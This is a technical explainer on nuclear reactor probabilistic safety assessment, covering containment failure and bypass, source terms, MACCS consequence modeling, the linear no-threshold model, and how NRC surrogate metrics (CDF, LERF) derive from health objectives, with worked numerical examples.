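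Without cooling, steam and gas build up until the containment leaks. The leak begins at 68 hours in the blackout with four hours of pumping, and at 48 hours in the blackout with none.

### Routes around the containment

Radioactivity can bypass the containment building through several paths in the cooling circuit. Steam generator tubes separate the reactor's water from pipes that lead outside, and relief valves on those pipes open to the air. A tube may break as the initiating event, or hot gas may break it after the core is damaged. In the second case, the tubes will probably survive if the hot leg breaks first, because the pressure falls. If a tube breaks first, radioactivity has an early path outside. A difference of minutes in the calculated failure times of the hot steel can therefore change whether an accident is classed as contained.

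High-pressure water can also burst into low-pressure pipes that run into the auxiliary building next door. For a break equivalent to a two-inch pipe, Hunter and colleagues calculate that filters and surfaces in that building hold back nearly all the caesium. For an eight-inch break with no water over it, 13 percent of the core's caesium escapes.

Finally, valves in pipes through the containment wall may fail to close, or the wall may already have a hole. The study finds that existing tears and maintenance errors contribute most to this risk. Large holes are less likely to go unnoticed while the plant is running.

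### The containment event tree

A containment event tree arranges these possibilities in roughly chronological order. The tree in the study by Hunter and colleagues has 12 questions and 148 paths. Its questions include how high the pressure is before the vessel fails, whether the crew restores cooling in time, whether the containment survives the vessel's failure, and whether sprays or pools of water remove particles from the escaping gas, a process called scrubbing.

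For the hypothetical plant, the analysis of core damage after a loss of grid power needs only three questions. The first is whether a steam generator tube breaks before the hot leg (probability 0.02). If it doesn't, the second is whether the containment fails at about the same time as the vessel (0.01). If the containment survives that, the third is whether it fails later (0.31).

| Path after core damage | Calculation | Probability |
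|---|---|---|
| Tube breaks first | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Containment fails with the vessel | 0.98 × 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Containment fails later | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Containment holds | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.69 | 0.67 |

The top two paths release a lot of radioactivity early, so the conditional probability of a large early release is 0.03.

Fires and earthquakes can damage the sprays and coolers directly. For the same reactor, *Level 2 PRA for Internal Fires, Seismic Events, and High Winds* (Ball, 2023) therefore gives the containment systems separate failure probabilities for earthquakes and identifies which fires would disable them.

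### Where the branch probabilities come from

Analysts start with computer codes that simulate the whole accident. MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, and MAAP, which the industry uses, both cover the melting core, the containment and the movement of fission products. Their results can differ substantially. Hunter and colleagues describe a comparison for Unit 1 at Fukushima in which MELCOR predicted two to three times as much hydrogen as MAAP. In MAAP, melted material blocks most of the steam flow through the core, while in MELCOR some gaps always remain. More steam flow causes more oxidation, and hotter gas in the hot leg makes that pipe more likely to break early.

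The developers checked both codes against small experiments. The disagreement comes from extending those results to a full reactor, so agreement with the experiments cannot show which code is right.

A simulation predicts the pressure in the containment, and a fragility curve gives the probability that the containment fails at that pressure. The curve often has the same form as the one for earthquakes, with peak pressure in place of ground shaking. Using a structural model with about 750,000 elements, Hunter and colleagues estimated that the steel liner starts to tear at a median of about 7.7 bar above atmospheric pressure, and that the building would fail more violently at about 11 bar. When pressure rises slowly, the tears grow until gas escapes as fast as it forms, so the building never reaches the higher pressure.

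If the containment's median failure pressure is 7.7 bar and the spread is 0.15, a value invented for illustration, a hydrogen burn that peaks at 4.8 bar has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the containment. A burn that peaks at 6.2 bar has a 7 percent chance. A moderate difference in predicted hydrogen can therefore change the branch probability by a factor of nearly a hundred.

The crew's actions are even harder to predict. After core damage, operators move from step-by-step emergency procedures to broader guidelines, and the accident may have ruined their instruments. Hunter and colleagues found no established method for estimating human error in these conditions, so they built one from parts of existing methods. They describe failure probabilities between 0.1 and 1 as typical once human reliability and equipment damage are included. Because random failures of safety equipment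 usually have probabilities below 0.01, the team didn't model them for systems used only after core damage.

Analysts must rely on judgment where codes and experiments leave gaps. The best-known systematic attempt to do this is the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), which assessed five American plants, including how their containments would perform in severe accidents. The project team assembled panels of specialists for the most uncertain questions, such as how much the pressure rises when the vessel fails. The specialists received training in expressing beliefs as probabilities, discussed the evidence, and then each gave a separate distribution. The team averaged the distributions with equal weights.

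Weighting experts equally avoids having to choose between them, but it gives pessimists a lot of influence over the average. If four experts put a probability at 0.001 and a fifth puts it at 0.1, the average is about 0.02, and 96 percent of it comes from the fifth expert. The spread of opinions is more informative than the average in such a case.

### How these probabilities differ from pump failure rates

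Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start by counting failures, such as three in a thousand attempts, and can improve the estimate with more tests. Too few reactor cores have melted to estimate the probability of a steam explosion this way. When an analyst gives one a probability of 0.01, most of that number may express ignorance of the exact conditions. If those were known, the outcome might be nearly the same every time.

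Part of the branch probability represents real variation, because a plant damage state includes accidents with different temperatures and amounts of melt. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, hydrogen burns in one of ten closely related simulations, which gives a branch probability of 0.1. They acknowledge that their model mixes variation with ignorance, which they call less than ideal.

The distinction matters when analysts add up results, because errors in the failure rates of many components partly cancel out. A mistake about how hot-leg pipes break would instead affect every high-pressure accident in the model and in the models of similar plants. One set of experiments can also correct a branch probability for many plants.

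NUREG-1150 estimated the mean probability of early containment failure, given core damage from internal events. It was about 1 percent for Surry and Zion, the two pressurized water reactors with large, strong containments, and around 7 percent for Sequoyah, where baskets of ice condense the steam. For the two boiling water reactors, Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf, it was around one half. The conference paper *NUREG-1150 risk assessment results* identifies their containments as a Mark I and a Mark III. Both designs depend on a pool of water to condense steam and have much less room for gas.

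Researchers have since revised some of the physics behind these figures:

- Experiments in the 1990s showed that the structures below the reactor trap much of the ejected melt. Analysts concluded that direct containment heating was very unlikely to break large dry containments.
- At Peach Bottom, much of the early failure probability came from melt spreading across the floor and burning through the steel shell. Later work found this unlikely if water covers the floor, but close to certain if the floor is dry.
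- An expert review in the mid-1990s judged that an explosion inside the vessel was too unlikely to matter much for the risk. WASH-1400 had given it a probability of about 1 in 100.
- For containments with ice, later analysis shifted attention from ejected melt to hydrogen burns during blackouts, when the igniters meant to burn the gas off safely have no power.

The finding that bypass matters more than early structural failure at plants like Surry has held up better. Hunter and colleagues studied a pressurized water reactor with a comparably strong containment and found that early failure accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total frequency, while tube ruptures and pipe breaks outside the containment account for 1.7 percent.

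### Release categories and source terms

Each path through the containment event tree ends in a release category, a group of outcomes with similar release routes, timing and scrubbing. Hunter and colleagues use 16 categories, which the table combines into eight groups. It shows how each group's share depends on when the analysts stop following the accident. The 36-hour and 60-hour cutoffs are counted from when the crew starts using the severe accident guidelines, and the seven-day cutoff from the initiating event.

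| Outcome | Share at 36 hours | Share at 60 hours | Share at 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube rupture | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Pipe break outside the containment | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Containment not sealed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Early containment failure | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Gas burn hours after vessel failure | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Slow overpressure | 0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
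| Melt-through of the base | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Containment intact | 82.3% | 40.5% | 34.6% |

The containment has held in more than four-fifths of cases after 36 hours, but in only about a third after a week. The model leaves out repairs, and any power that returns later than Level 1 allows, so the one-week column understates what people could do in that time. The 36-hour column in effect assumes that someone stops every accident by then, which is optimistic. The shares of early failure and bypass are the same in all three columns, so a measure based on them depends much less on the choice of end time.

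Each category also needs a source term, which analysts usually take from one simulated accident that represents the category. Hunter and colleagues simulated variations of the same accidents, and the pairs below show what makes a release large. The last two columns give the share of the core's caesium and iodine that reaches the environment.

| Accident | Variation | Containment fails or bypass begins | Caesium | Iodine |
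|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service water | Slow overpressure | 90 hours | <1% | <1% |
| Loss of service water | Containment assumed to fail with the vessel | 22 hours | 16% | 15% |
| Loss of feedwater | Tubes break, then the hot leg | 10 hours | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Loss of feedwater | Tubes break, hot leg assumed to hold | 10 hours | 9.2% | 23% |
| Initial tube rupture | Damaged steam generator receives water | At the start | <1% | <1% |
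| Initial tube rupture | Relief valve sticks open | At the start | 25% | 34% |

Most fission products leave the fuel as vapors and condense into fine particles, which settle on floors and walls given enough time. Three more days in a closed containment reduce the caesium release after a loss of service water from 16 percent to under 1 percent. Some of the iodine on hot surfaces later evaporates, which determines the size of many late releases. Noble gases such as xenon neither settle nor react, so most of them escape in both cases, 68 percent when the containment fails late and 99 percent when it fails early.

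Timing also matters relative to the emergency response. In the tube rupture with the stuck valve, the cladding takes about 50 hours to reach 1,200 °C. But the crew doesn't declare a general emergency, the highest alert level, until 47 hours into the accident, so people nearby have little warning.

Using one source term for a whole category loses information. In preliminary calculations of the harm outside the plant, Hunter and colleagues looked for categories in which the chosen source term gave a result more than twice or less than half the average for the candidate source terms. Slow overpressure failures were one such category, which was part of the reason for putting gas burns in separate categories, since they release more and sooner. Both the size and the frequency of each release are therefore uncertain, but a range given for LERF covers only the frequency.

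### Releases from the hypothetical plant

The same calculation gives different probabilities for the hypothetical plant's other accidents. After a small pipe break, the pressure is lower and the containment usually has power for its coolers, so the probability of a large early release is 0.02 and that of a late failure is 0.1. After a steam generator tube rupture, the path to the outside is already open, but the crew closes it or keeps the break under water in half of the cases, so the probability of a large early release is 0.5. The plant's analysts assign no late containment failures to this accident.

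| Initiating event | CDF per year | Probability of large early release | LERF per year | Probability of late failure | Late failure frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small pipe break | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1 × 10⁻⁵** | | **7.4 × 10⁻⁷** | | **2.1 × 10⁻⁶** |

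The tube rupture contributes 10 percent of the CDF but about two-thirds of the LERF, so the owner's choice between better diesels and fewer tube ruptures depends on which metric the regulator uses. Better diesels that halved the CDF from grid loss would reduce total CDF by 30 percent and late failures by 43 percent, but LERF by only 12 percent. Halving the frequency of tube ruptures would reduce CDF by 5 percent and LERF by 34 percent.

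The hypothetical plant exaggerates how often tube ruptures damage the core. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, tube ruptures as initiating events contribute only 0.2 percent of the CDF, and most of the tube failures in the study's release categories happen after the core has overheated. A real plant's LERF can therefore depend heavily on calculations of whether the tubes or the hot leg fail first, and there are no operating records from which to count such failures.

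## Level 3: from a release to deaths, contaminated land and cost

Level 2 ends with a short list of possible releases, each with a frequency and a source term. American analysts estimate the harm from each release with MACCS, a computer code that Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC. MACCS simulates each release under hundreds of samples of real weather, calculates the doses people would receive, and estimates the deaths, contaminated land and cost. The analysts average the results over the weather samples and weight them by the frequency of each release.

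### Weather and dispersion

The weather data usually come from a year of hourly measurements at the site, which gives 8,760 possible starting times for a release. Analysts group these hours by wind speed, rain and air stability, and draw a sample from each group. A random draw from the whole year could miss the rare combinations that do the most harm, such as a downpour that starts as the plume passes over a town.

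As the wind carries the plume along, turbulence spreads it sideways and upwards. MACCS assumes that the concentration follows a bell curve in both directions. For a release at ground level, the concentration on the ground directly downwind is given by

χ/Q = 1 / (π u σy σz)

where χ is the concentration, Q the release rate, u the wind speed, and σy and σz the horizontal and vertical spread of the plume, which grow with distance. Multiplying χ/Q by the total amount released gives the concentration added up over the whole time the plume takes to pass, and this determines how much a person breathes in.

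Suppose a plant releases 10¹⁵ becquerels of iodine-131, about 0.03 percent of what a large core contains. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) A person stands 1 km directly downwind, in a wind of 2 m/s, until the plume has passed, breathing 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ cubic meters of air per second. Each becquerel inhaled gives a dose of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts (Sv), a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to different organs. In neutral air, which is typical of an overcast day, the dose is

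10¹⁵ × 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.19 Sv

| Air | σy | σz | χ/Q | Inhaled dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (overcast day) | 68 m | 32 m | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ s/m³ | 0.19 Sv |
| Stable (clear, calm night) | 34 m | 14 m | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ s/m³ | 0.87 Sv |

The dose is more than four times as high on the calm night because the air hardly mixes. A higher release can reverse this. If the center of the plume is at height H, the concentration on the ground is multiplied by exp(−H²/2σz²). For a plume 50 meters up, this factor is about 0.3 in neutral air and 0.0017 in stable air. The dose at 1 km is then nearly forty times lower on the calm night than on the overcast day, although the plume will reach the ground farther away. Hot releases rise, so MACCS also requires the heat content of the release as an input.

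The example leaves out changes of wind during the release, the shelter of buildings, and the loss of material from the plume as it travels. It also covers only one substance and one way of receiving a dose. The sievert figures could mislead because inhaled iodine collects in the thyroid. The thyroid would receive about 4 Sv in the first case and 17 Sv in the second, while the rest of the body would receive very little. Such a dose could cause thyroid cancer years later, especially in children, but would not kill anyone within weeks.

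### From contamination to dose

MACCS adds up the doses to each organ from all the substances in the source term. People receive radiation from the passing cloud, material they inhale, and material that settles on the ground. Later they may inhale contaminated dust or eat contaminated food.

In dry weather, the amount that settles on a square meter is the time-summed concentration multiplied by a deposition velocity, which for fine particles is often a few millimeters per second. If the release in the example were caesium-137 instead of iodine, a deposition velocity of 3 mm/s in neutral air would leave about 2.2 × 10⁸ becquerels on each square meter at 1 km.

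Rain removes particles much faster than dry deposition does. Light rain can wash out about one ten-thousandth of the airborne particles each second, or 30 percent in an hour. In the same hour, dry deposition would remove only about 1 percent from a plume mixed through the lowest kilometer of air. A shower can therefore leave a heavily contaminated patch far from the plant while places closer to the plant stay fairly clean.

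### Early deaths and the time to escape

Large doses kill within weeks or months, mainly by destroying the bone marrow. Analysts usually describe the risk with a steep curve:

P = 1 − exp[−ln 2 × (D/D₅₀)^β]

Here D is the dose to the marrow in grays (joules of energy absorbed per kilogram), D₅₀ is the dose that kills half of the people exposed, and β sets how steeply the risk rises with dose. Analysts set the risk to zero below a threshold of roughly 2 grays. With round values of 4 grays for D₅₀ and 5 for β, halving the dose from 4 to 2 grays cuts the share of people killed from 50 percent to about 2 percent. The calculated number of early deaths therefore depends heavily on where people are when the plume arrives.

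MACCS divides the population into groups with different delays and travel speeds. Schoolchildren may leave early by bus and hospital patients much later, while people from areas outside the evacuation zone add to the traffic. Analysts often assume that about 0.5 percent of residents never leave. A house blocks some radiation and keeps out some contaminated air for a while. A car gives less protection, so people caught by the plume in a traffic jam may receive a higher dose than those who stayed indoors. In the model, people outside the evacuation zone relocate within hours or days if their projected dose exceeds a set level.

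*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project, Volume 3x* (Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues, 2022) lists the warning time for each type of release at the two-reactor site, measured from the declaration of a general emergency until 1 percent of the core's iodine has escaped. The table combines these times with a hypothetical evacuation in which 0.5 percent of residents stay and the rest leave at a steady rate between one and four hours after the declaration. The last column adds a two-hour delay for everyone, such as a damaged bridge might cause.

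| Accident | Warning time | Residents still there | With a two-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe break outside the containment | 1.95 hours | 68% | 100% |
| Steam generator tubes break after core damage | 3 hours | 34% | 100% |
| Initial tube rupture, relief valve open | 4 hours | 0.5% | 67% |
| Slow overpressure of the containment | 143 hours | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the initial tube rupture, the delay exposes more than a hundred times as many people. It makes no difference in the slow overpressure accident. In the pipe break it raises the number by only half, because most people would still be there even without the delay. An analyst who assumes a smooth evacuation can therefore be right about most accidents but badly wrong about a few that may account for most of the early deaths.

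The doses also leave out the harm evacuation causes. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 deaths, many among old people, to the hardships of evacuation and displacement after the 2011 accident. MACCS counts deaths from radiation but not from evacuation, so assuming that everyone leaves quickly lowers the calculated death toll.

### Cancer and the linear no-threshold assumption

For cancer, the NRC uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small. A common round value for the added risk of dying of cancer is 5 percent per sievert. At that rate, a dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) would add 0.05 percentage points to a person's baseline risk of about 20 percent.

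Detecting an increase as small as one from 20 percent to 20.05 percent would, by the usual statistical standards, take two groups of about ten million people each, alike in everything but the dose. The straight line is mainly an extrapolation from people who received larger doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings, although some large studies of nuclear workers support it at lower doses.

The choice of dose-response model greatly affects Level 3 results. In an alternative calculation, Sancaktar and colleagues counted cancers only among people who received more than 50 mSv in a year or 100 mSv over a lifetime, which lowered the calculated cancer risk by a factor of more than 100. They took these cutoffs from a 2010 statement by the Health Physics Society, a professional association. In 2019 the society revised the statement, removing the cutoffs and advising against estimating risks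 from doses near or below natural background.

The reduction is so large because most of the cancer risk comes from small doses that people receive over many years after returning home. The study assumes people can return if they would receive no more than 20 mSv in the year of the accident and 5 mSv in each later year. A person living just within those limits would never reach the yearly cutoff, and would need 17 years to reach the lifetime cutoff even if the contamination never faded. The alternative model therefore excludes nearly all the doses that the return rules permit.

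In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump required the NRC to reconsider LNT, but the agency's proposed rule of July 1, 2026 keeps it. In *Reconsidering LNT*, Devanney quotes the proposal's finding of "insufficient evidence to refute the use of the LNT model". Unless the final rule differs, Level 3 assessments for the NRC will continue to count cancers from very small doses.

Devanney, a strong critic of LNT, argues that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received at once. In a passage he quotes, the NRC answers that a threshold would require completely effective repair. Both can be right, since imperfect repair could greatly reduce the risk per sievert at low dose rates without eliminating it. The LNT figures would then be too high, though perhaps by much less than a factor of 100.

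He also says that evidence from two groups of people clearly refutes the model. Among women who painted watch dials with radium, bone cancers appeared only after very high doses. This is good evidence of a practical threshold for one rare cancer, but it doesn't settle whether other cancers have one. The second group lived in Taipei apartments built with steel contaminated by radioactive cobalt. Early reports found remarkably few cancers among them, but later follow-up linked higher doses to more leukemia. His complaint that the proposal cites no data on radiation harm is harder to dismiss, because the agency calls its standards science-based.

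### Land and cost

After the emergency, MACCS works out whether people can live in each area again. The dose limits of 20 mSv and 5 mSv come from US Environmental Protection Agency guidelines. Sancaktar and colleagues use them as a stand-in because nobody knows what cleanup standard the authorities would require after a severe accident.

Ground with a million becquerels of caesium-137 per square meter gives a person who is always outdoors about 17 mSv a year. If time spent indoors reduces this to 40 percent, the dose is about 7 mSv, which is within the limit for the first year but above the limit for later years. Cleanup that removes two-thirds of the contamination would lower the dose to 2.3 mSv, which is low enough for people to return.

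In the earlier example, over 200 times as much caesium settled on the ground at 1 km. On the same assumptions, residents there would receive about 1.5 Sv a year. The same cleanup would reduce this to 0.5 Sv a year, and thirty years of decay would only halve that. MACCS treats such land as closed for a long period, or as written off if reclaiming it would take too long or cost more than the property is worth. The code adds up the costs of housing evacuees, decontamination, lost use of property, written-off land and discarded crops.

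A stricter limit for return would reduce the calculated number of cancers but increase the cost, because more land would need cleaning or stay closed. A low cancer figure for an accident therefore partly reflects assumptions about how many people give up their homes and for how long. Sancaktar and colleagues note that these long-term protective measures account for most of the economic impact.

To weigh health against money, analysts put a price on radiation dose. They add up everyone's doses in rem to get a total in person-rem, where one rem is 10 mSv. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, its guidance for cost-benefit studies, includes worked examples at $2,000 and at $4,000 per person-rem. With a cancer risk of 5 percent per sievert, the higher price is equivalent to $8 million per death. Many of the examples count harm only within 50 miles of the plant. Since the linear no-threshold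 (LNT) model assigns some risk to every dose, moving that boundary outwards adds people and raises the total, even where individual doses are tiny.

### Results for the two-reactor site

According to the Federal Register (2025), the site in the NRC's project has two Westinghouse pressurized water reactors with large dry containments. The NRC calls it only the reference plant in the project's reports. In its overview of fires, earthquakes and high winds, the NRC combines those hazards with internal events and floods for one reactor at power. The cancer columns in the table give the average yearly risk of cancer death for a person living within ten miles. All figures are for a year of continuous running. The later equipment is the portable backup equipment and new pump seals described earlier.

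| Hazard | CDF, 2012 | Cancer risk, 2012 | CDF with later equipment | Cancer risk with later equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fires | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Earthquakes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| High winds | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
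| **Total** | **1.5 × 10⁻⁴** | **6.5 × 10⁻⁸** | **9.3 × 10⁻⁵** | **4.0 × 10⁻⁸** |

The total for 2012 is about a thirtieth of the NRC's health objective for cancer, and the later equipment lowers it to about a fiftieth. Dividing the cancer risk by the CDF gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per core damage accident for most hazards and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for earthquakes. Part of that difference arises because the method overstates the total release frequency when many components have high failure probabilities. For earthquakes, it gives a total release frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is higher than the CDF.

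The average risk of early death within about a mile of the site boundary is 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ a year for the plant as of 2012. The NRC attributes this low risk mainly to warning times long enough for effective evacuation.

Early deaths and cancer deaths come mostly from different accidents. For internal events and floods, Sancaktar and colleagues find that pipe breaks outside the containment account for 89 percent of the early-death risk. Slow overpressure accounts for 69 percent of the cancer risk, and gas burning hours after vessel failure accounts for another 23 percent. The later equipment mainly prevents accidents that begin with a blackout or a leak through the pump seals, so it lowers the cancer risk by 63 percent but the early-death risk by only 6 percent.

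The cancer risk also depends on how long the release lasts. Stopping it after about two days instead of seven would reduce the cancer risk from internal events and floods by more than 70 percent, but would hardly change the risk of early death.

Sancaktar and colleagues also estimate that an accident would cause more than one early death within 50 miles less than once in 100 billion years, and more than one cancer death within 100 miles about once in 16,000 years. The second frequency, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year, is almost the same as the CDF from these causes. Under LNT, nearly every core damage accident in the model causes some cancer deaths, because it exposes a great many people to very small doses. Sancaktar and colleagues do not expect these cancers to be statistically detectable.

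A figure like 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ is too small to take literally, because the risk from what the analysts left out could easily be larger. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that they overlooked something that makes the true risk of early death 10⁻⁷ a year, that possibility alone contributes 10⁻¹² a year, more than the whole calculated risk. The result is still good evidence that early deaths are very unlikely in the accidents they modeled.

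By October 2026 the NRC had issued drafts of all eight volumes of the project. The draft dates below for Volumes 2 to 8 come from the NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)*. The agency has also released its responses to comments in *L3PRA Project Volumes 2 and 3 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2025) and in similar packages for Volume 4 (2025) and Volume 5 (2026).

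| Volume | Subject | Latest published step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary | Draft for comment, May 2026 |
| 2 | Site, plant and approach | Draft April 2022, responses September 2025 |
| 3 | Reactor at power: internal events and floods | Draft April 2022, responses September 2025 |
| 4 | Reactor at power: fires, earthquakes, high winds | Draft August 2023, responses September 2025 |
| 5 | Reactor at low power and shut down | Draft September 2025, responses July 2026 |
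| 6 | Spent fuel pools | Draft June 2025 |
| 7 | Spent fuel in dry casks | Draft July 2024 |
| 8 | Whole site | Draft August 2025 |

The NRC (2022) warns against using the reports to judge the risk of the actual plant. The plant's operator supplied the data voluntarily, and the analysts changed some of it to fit the agency's methods.

### The hypothetical plant's risk to its neighbors

The hypothetical plant has a CDF of 10⁻⁵ and a LERF of 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. To finish its assessment without a full run of MACCS, assume that a large early release kills an average person close to the plant with probability 0.03. Assume also that a core damage accident gives an average person within ten miles a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer. The yearly risks to an individual are then

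Early death: 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.03 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸

Cancer death: 10⁻⁵ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁸

Both assumptions are pessimistic compared with the NRC's results. The assumed cancer probability is about ten times the 4 × 10⁻⁴ calculated for the two-reactor site. Dividing that site's early-death risk by its LERF of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the assumed 0.03 is some 75,000 times higher. Few other quantities in a PSA can vary so much between two defensible analyses. The probability of early death would be closer to 0.03 at a plant with less warning, slower evacuation or larger releases.

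These are risks to an average individual, so they stay the same if the surrounding population grows. With 50,000 people living within ten miles, a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁸ means an expected 0.002 cancer deaths a year in that area, and with 500,000 people it means 0.02. This difference may soon matter more in the United States. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a separate proposed rule from July 2026, would keep the agency's preference for thinly populated sites but allow denser ones if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justifies them. It would also loosen emergency planning rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency aims to finalize the rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. CDF and LERF don't depend on how many people live nearby, so only a Level 3 assessment could show how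 many more deaths to expect at a denser site.

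## How core damage frequency came to stand in for risk to health

The NRC's goals for reactor safety limit people's risk of death, but its staff seldom calculate that risk when they judge a plant. They look at CDF and LERF instead. These are surrogate metrics, numbers that stand in for the harm of interest and are easier to calculate.

### The 1986 safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe a reactor had to be. The agency's governing body, the Commission, responded in 1986 with a policy statement that set two qualitative goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of any individual. The second is that the risks to society from nuclear plants should be no greater than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

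To check whether plants meet these goals, the Commission set two quantitative health objectives:

- **Early death.** For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- **Cancer.** For people living within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

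Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 × 10⁻⁴, and their risk of cancer death about 2 × 10⁻³, so the objectives are

Early death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The distances differ because doses large enough to kill quickly occur mostly near the plant, while smaller doses also occur much farther away. If nobody lives within a mile of the plant, analysts assume for the calculation that someone does.

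Death rates have changed since then. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reports that the accidental death rate reached 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate fell to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Using the new rates would loosen the early-death objective and tighten the cancer objective, each by about a third. A rise in overdoses is a poor reason to permit riskier reactors, and White doubts that overdoses belong in the total. Cancer rates also vary by place, so an objective based on local rates would allow a plant in Mississippi about 50 percent more cancer risk than one in Utah. The NRC has kept the original round numbers.

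The objectives are aims, not legal limits. The Commission stated that exceeding 0.1 percent would not in itself mean a significant added risk.

### From a health objective to an accident frequency

If an accident kills a given person with a known probability, the health objective determines how often such accidents may happen:

permitted frequency = health objective ÷ probability of death, given the accident

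White, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, explains how NRC staff applied this formula in a 2007 study, NUREG-1860. A real plant can have many types of accident, and the risk to an individual is the sum of each type's frequency multiplied by the probability that it would kill that person. The staff simplified the sum by assuming that a single severe type accounts for all the risk. They took the probabilities of death from the Level 3 assessment of Surry, one of the five plants in NUREG-1150.

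For early death, they assumed a large failure of the containment before people nearby had left. In the Surry assessment, such a release gave an average person within a mile a 0.03 chance of dying soon afterwards:

LERF = 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year, rounded down to 10⁻⁵

For cancer, they assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large release through a failed containment, but only after evacuation. The worst such release at Surry gave an average person within ten miles a 0.004 chance of dying of cancer:

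CDF = 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, rounded down to 10⁻⁴

The assessment of the hypothetical plant in the previous section used these two probabilities. The plant's early-death risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ is about 4 percent of the objective for early deaths, and its cancer risk of 4 × 10⁻⁸ is 2 percent of the objective for cancer deaths.

A plant can have a low CDF and still miss the early-death objective. NUREG-1150 estimated that the chance of early containment failure was around one half at two of the plants it studied. If a plant like that had a CDF of 10⁻⁴ and all those failures caused large releases before evacuation, the early-death risk would be 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is three times the objective, so regulators need LERF as well as CDF.

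### How much margin the surrogates contain

| | Early death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Assumed probability of death | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Surrogate | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk at the surrogate value, as a share of the objective | 60% | 20% |
| Risk calculated for Surry, per year | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cancer calculation is very pessimistic. The release used to derive the 0.004 has a frequency of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year at Surry and contributes 0.2 percent of that plant's cancer risk. If the 0.004 is replaced with the 4 × 10⁻⁴ calculated for the NRC's two-reactor site, a CDF as high as 5 × 10⁻³ would meet the health objective, 50 times the surrogate. As it stood in 2012, the reactor there had a CDF above the 10⁻⁴ benchmark, although its cancer risk was only a thirtieth of the health objective.

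The margin for early death is thinner. White lists seven types of release that account for most of Surry's early-death risk. Weighted by frequency, their average probability of death is about 0.011, so a LERF of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ would meet the objective. But one of the seven has a probability of 0.034, slightly above the value the staff used. Many American reactors are also larger than Surry's, which produces 2,441 megawatts of heat, and a larger core contains more fission products. A plant where the probability of death from a large early release was 0.06 would exceed the objective at a LERF of 10⁻⁵, though White calls the staff's assumptions bounding for large light-water reactors.

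Newer calculations, such as the very low early-death risk at the two-reactor site, suggest that the error is usually in the other direction. The margin depends on the plant and its evacuation plan, so a single pair of numbers cannot represent it. Ferrante and Lewis (2021) reexamine the subject in *Technical Evaluation of the Margins Between Established Risk Goals and Health Objectives*, using newer research on severe accidents.

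The derivation also assumes a large water-cooled reactor with a conventional core. A 2026 rule for other designs uses different measures, described in a later section.

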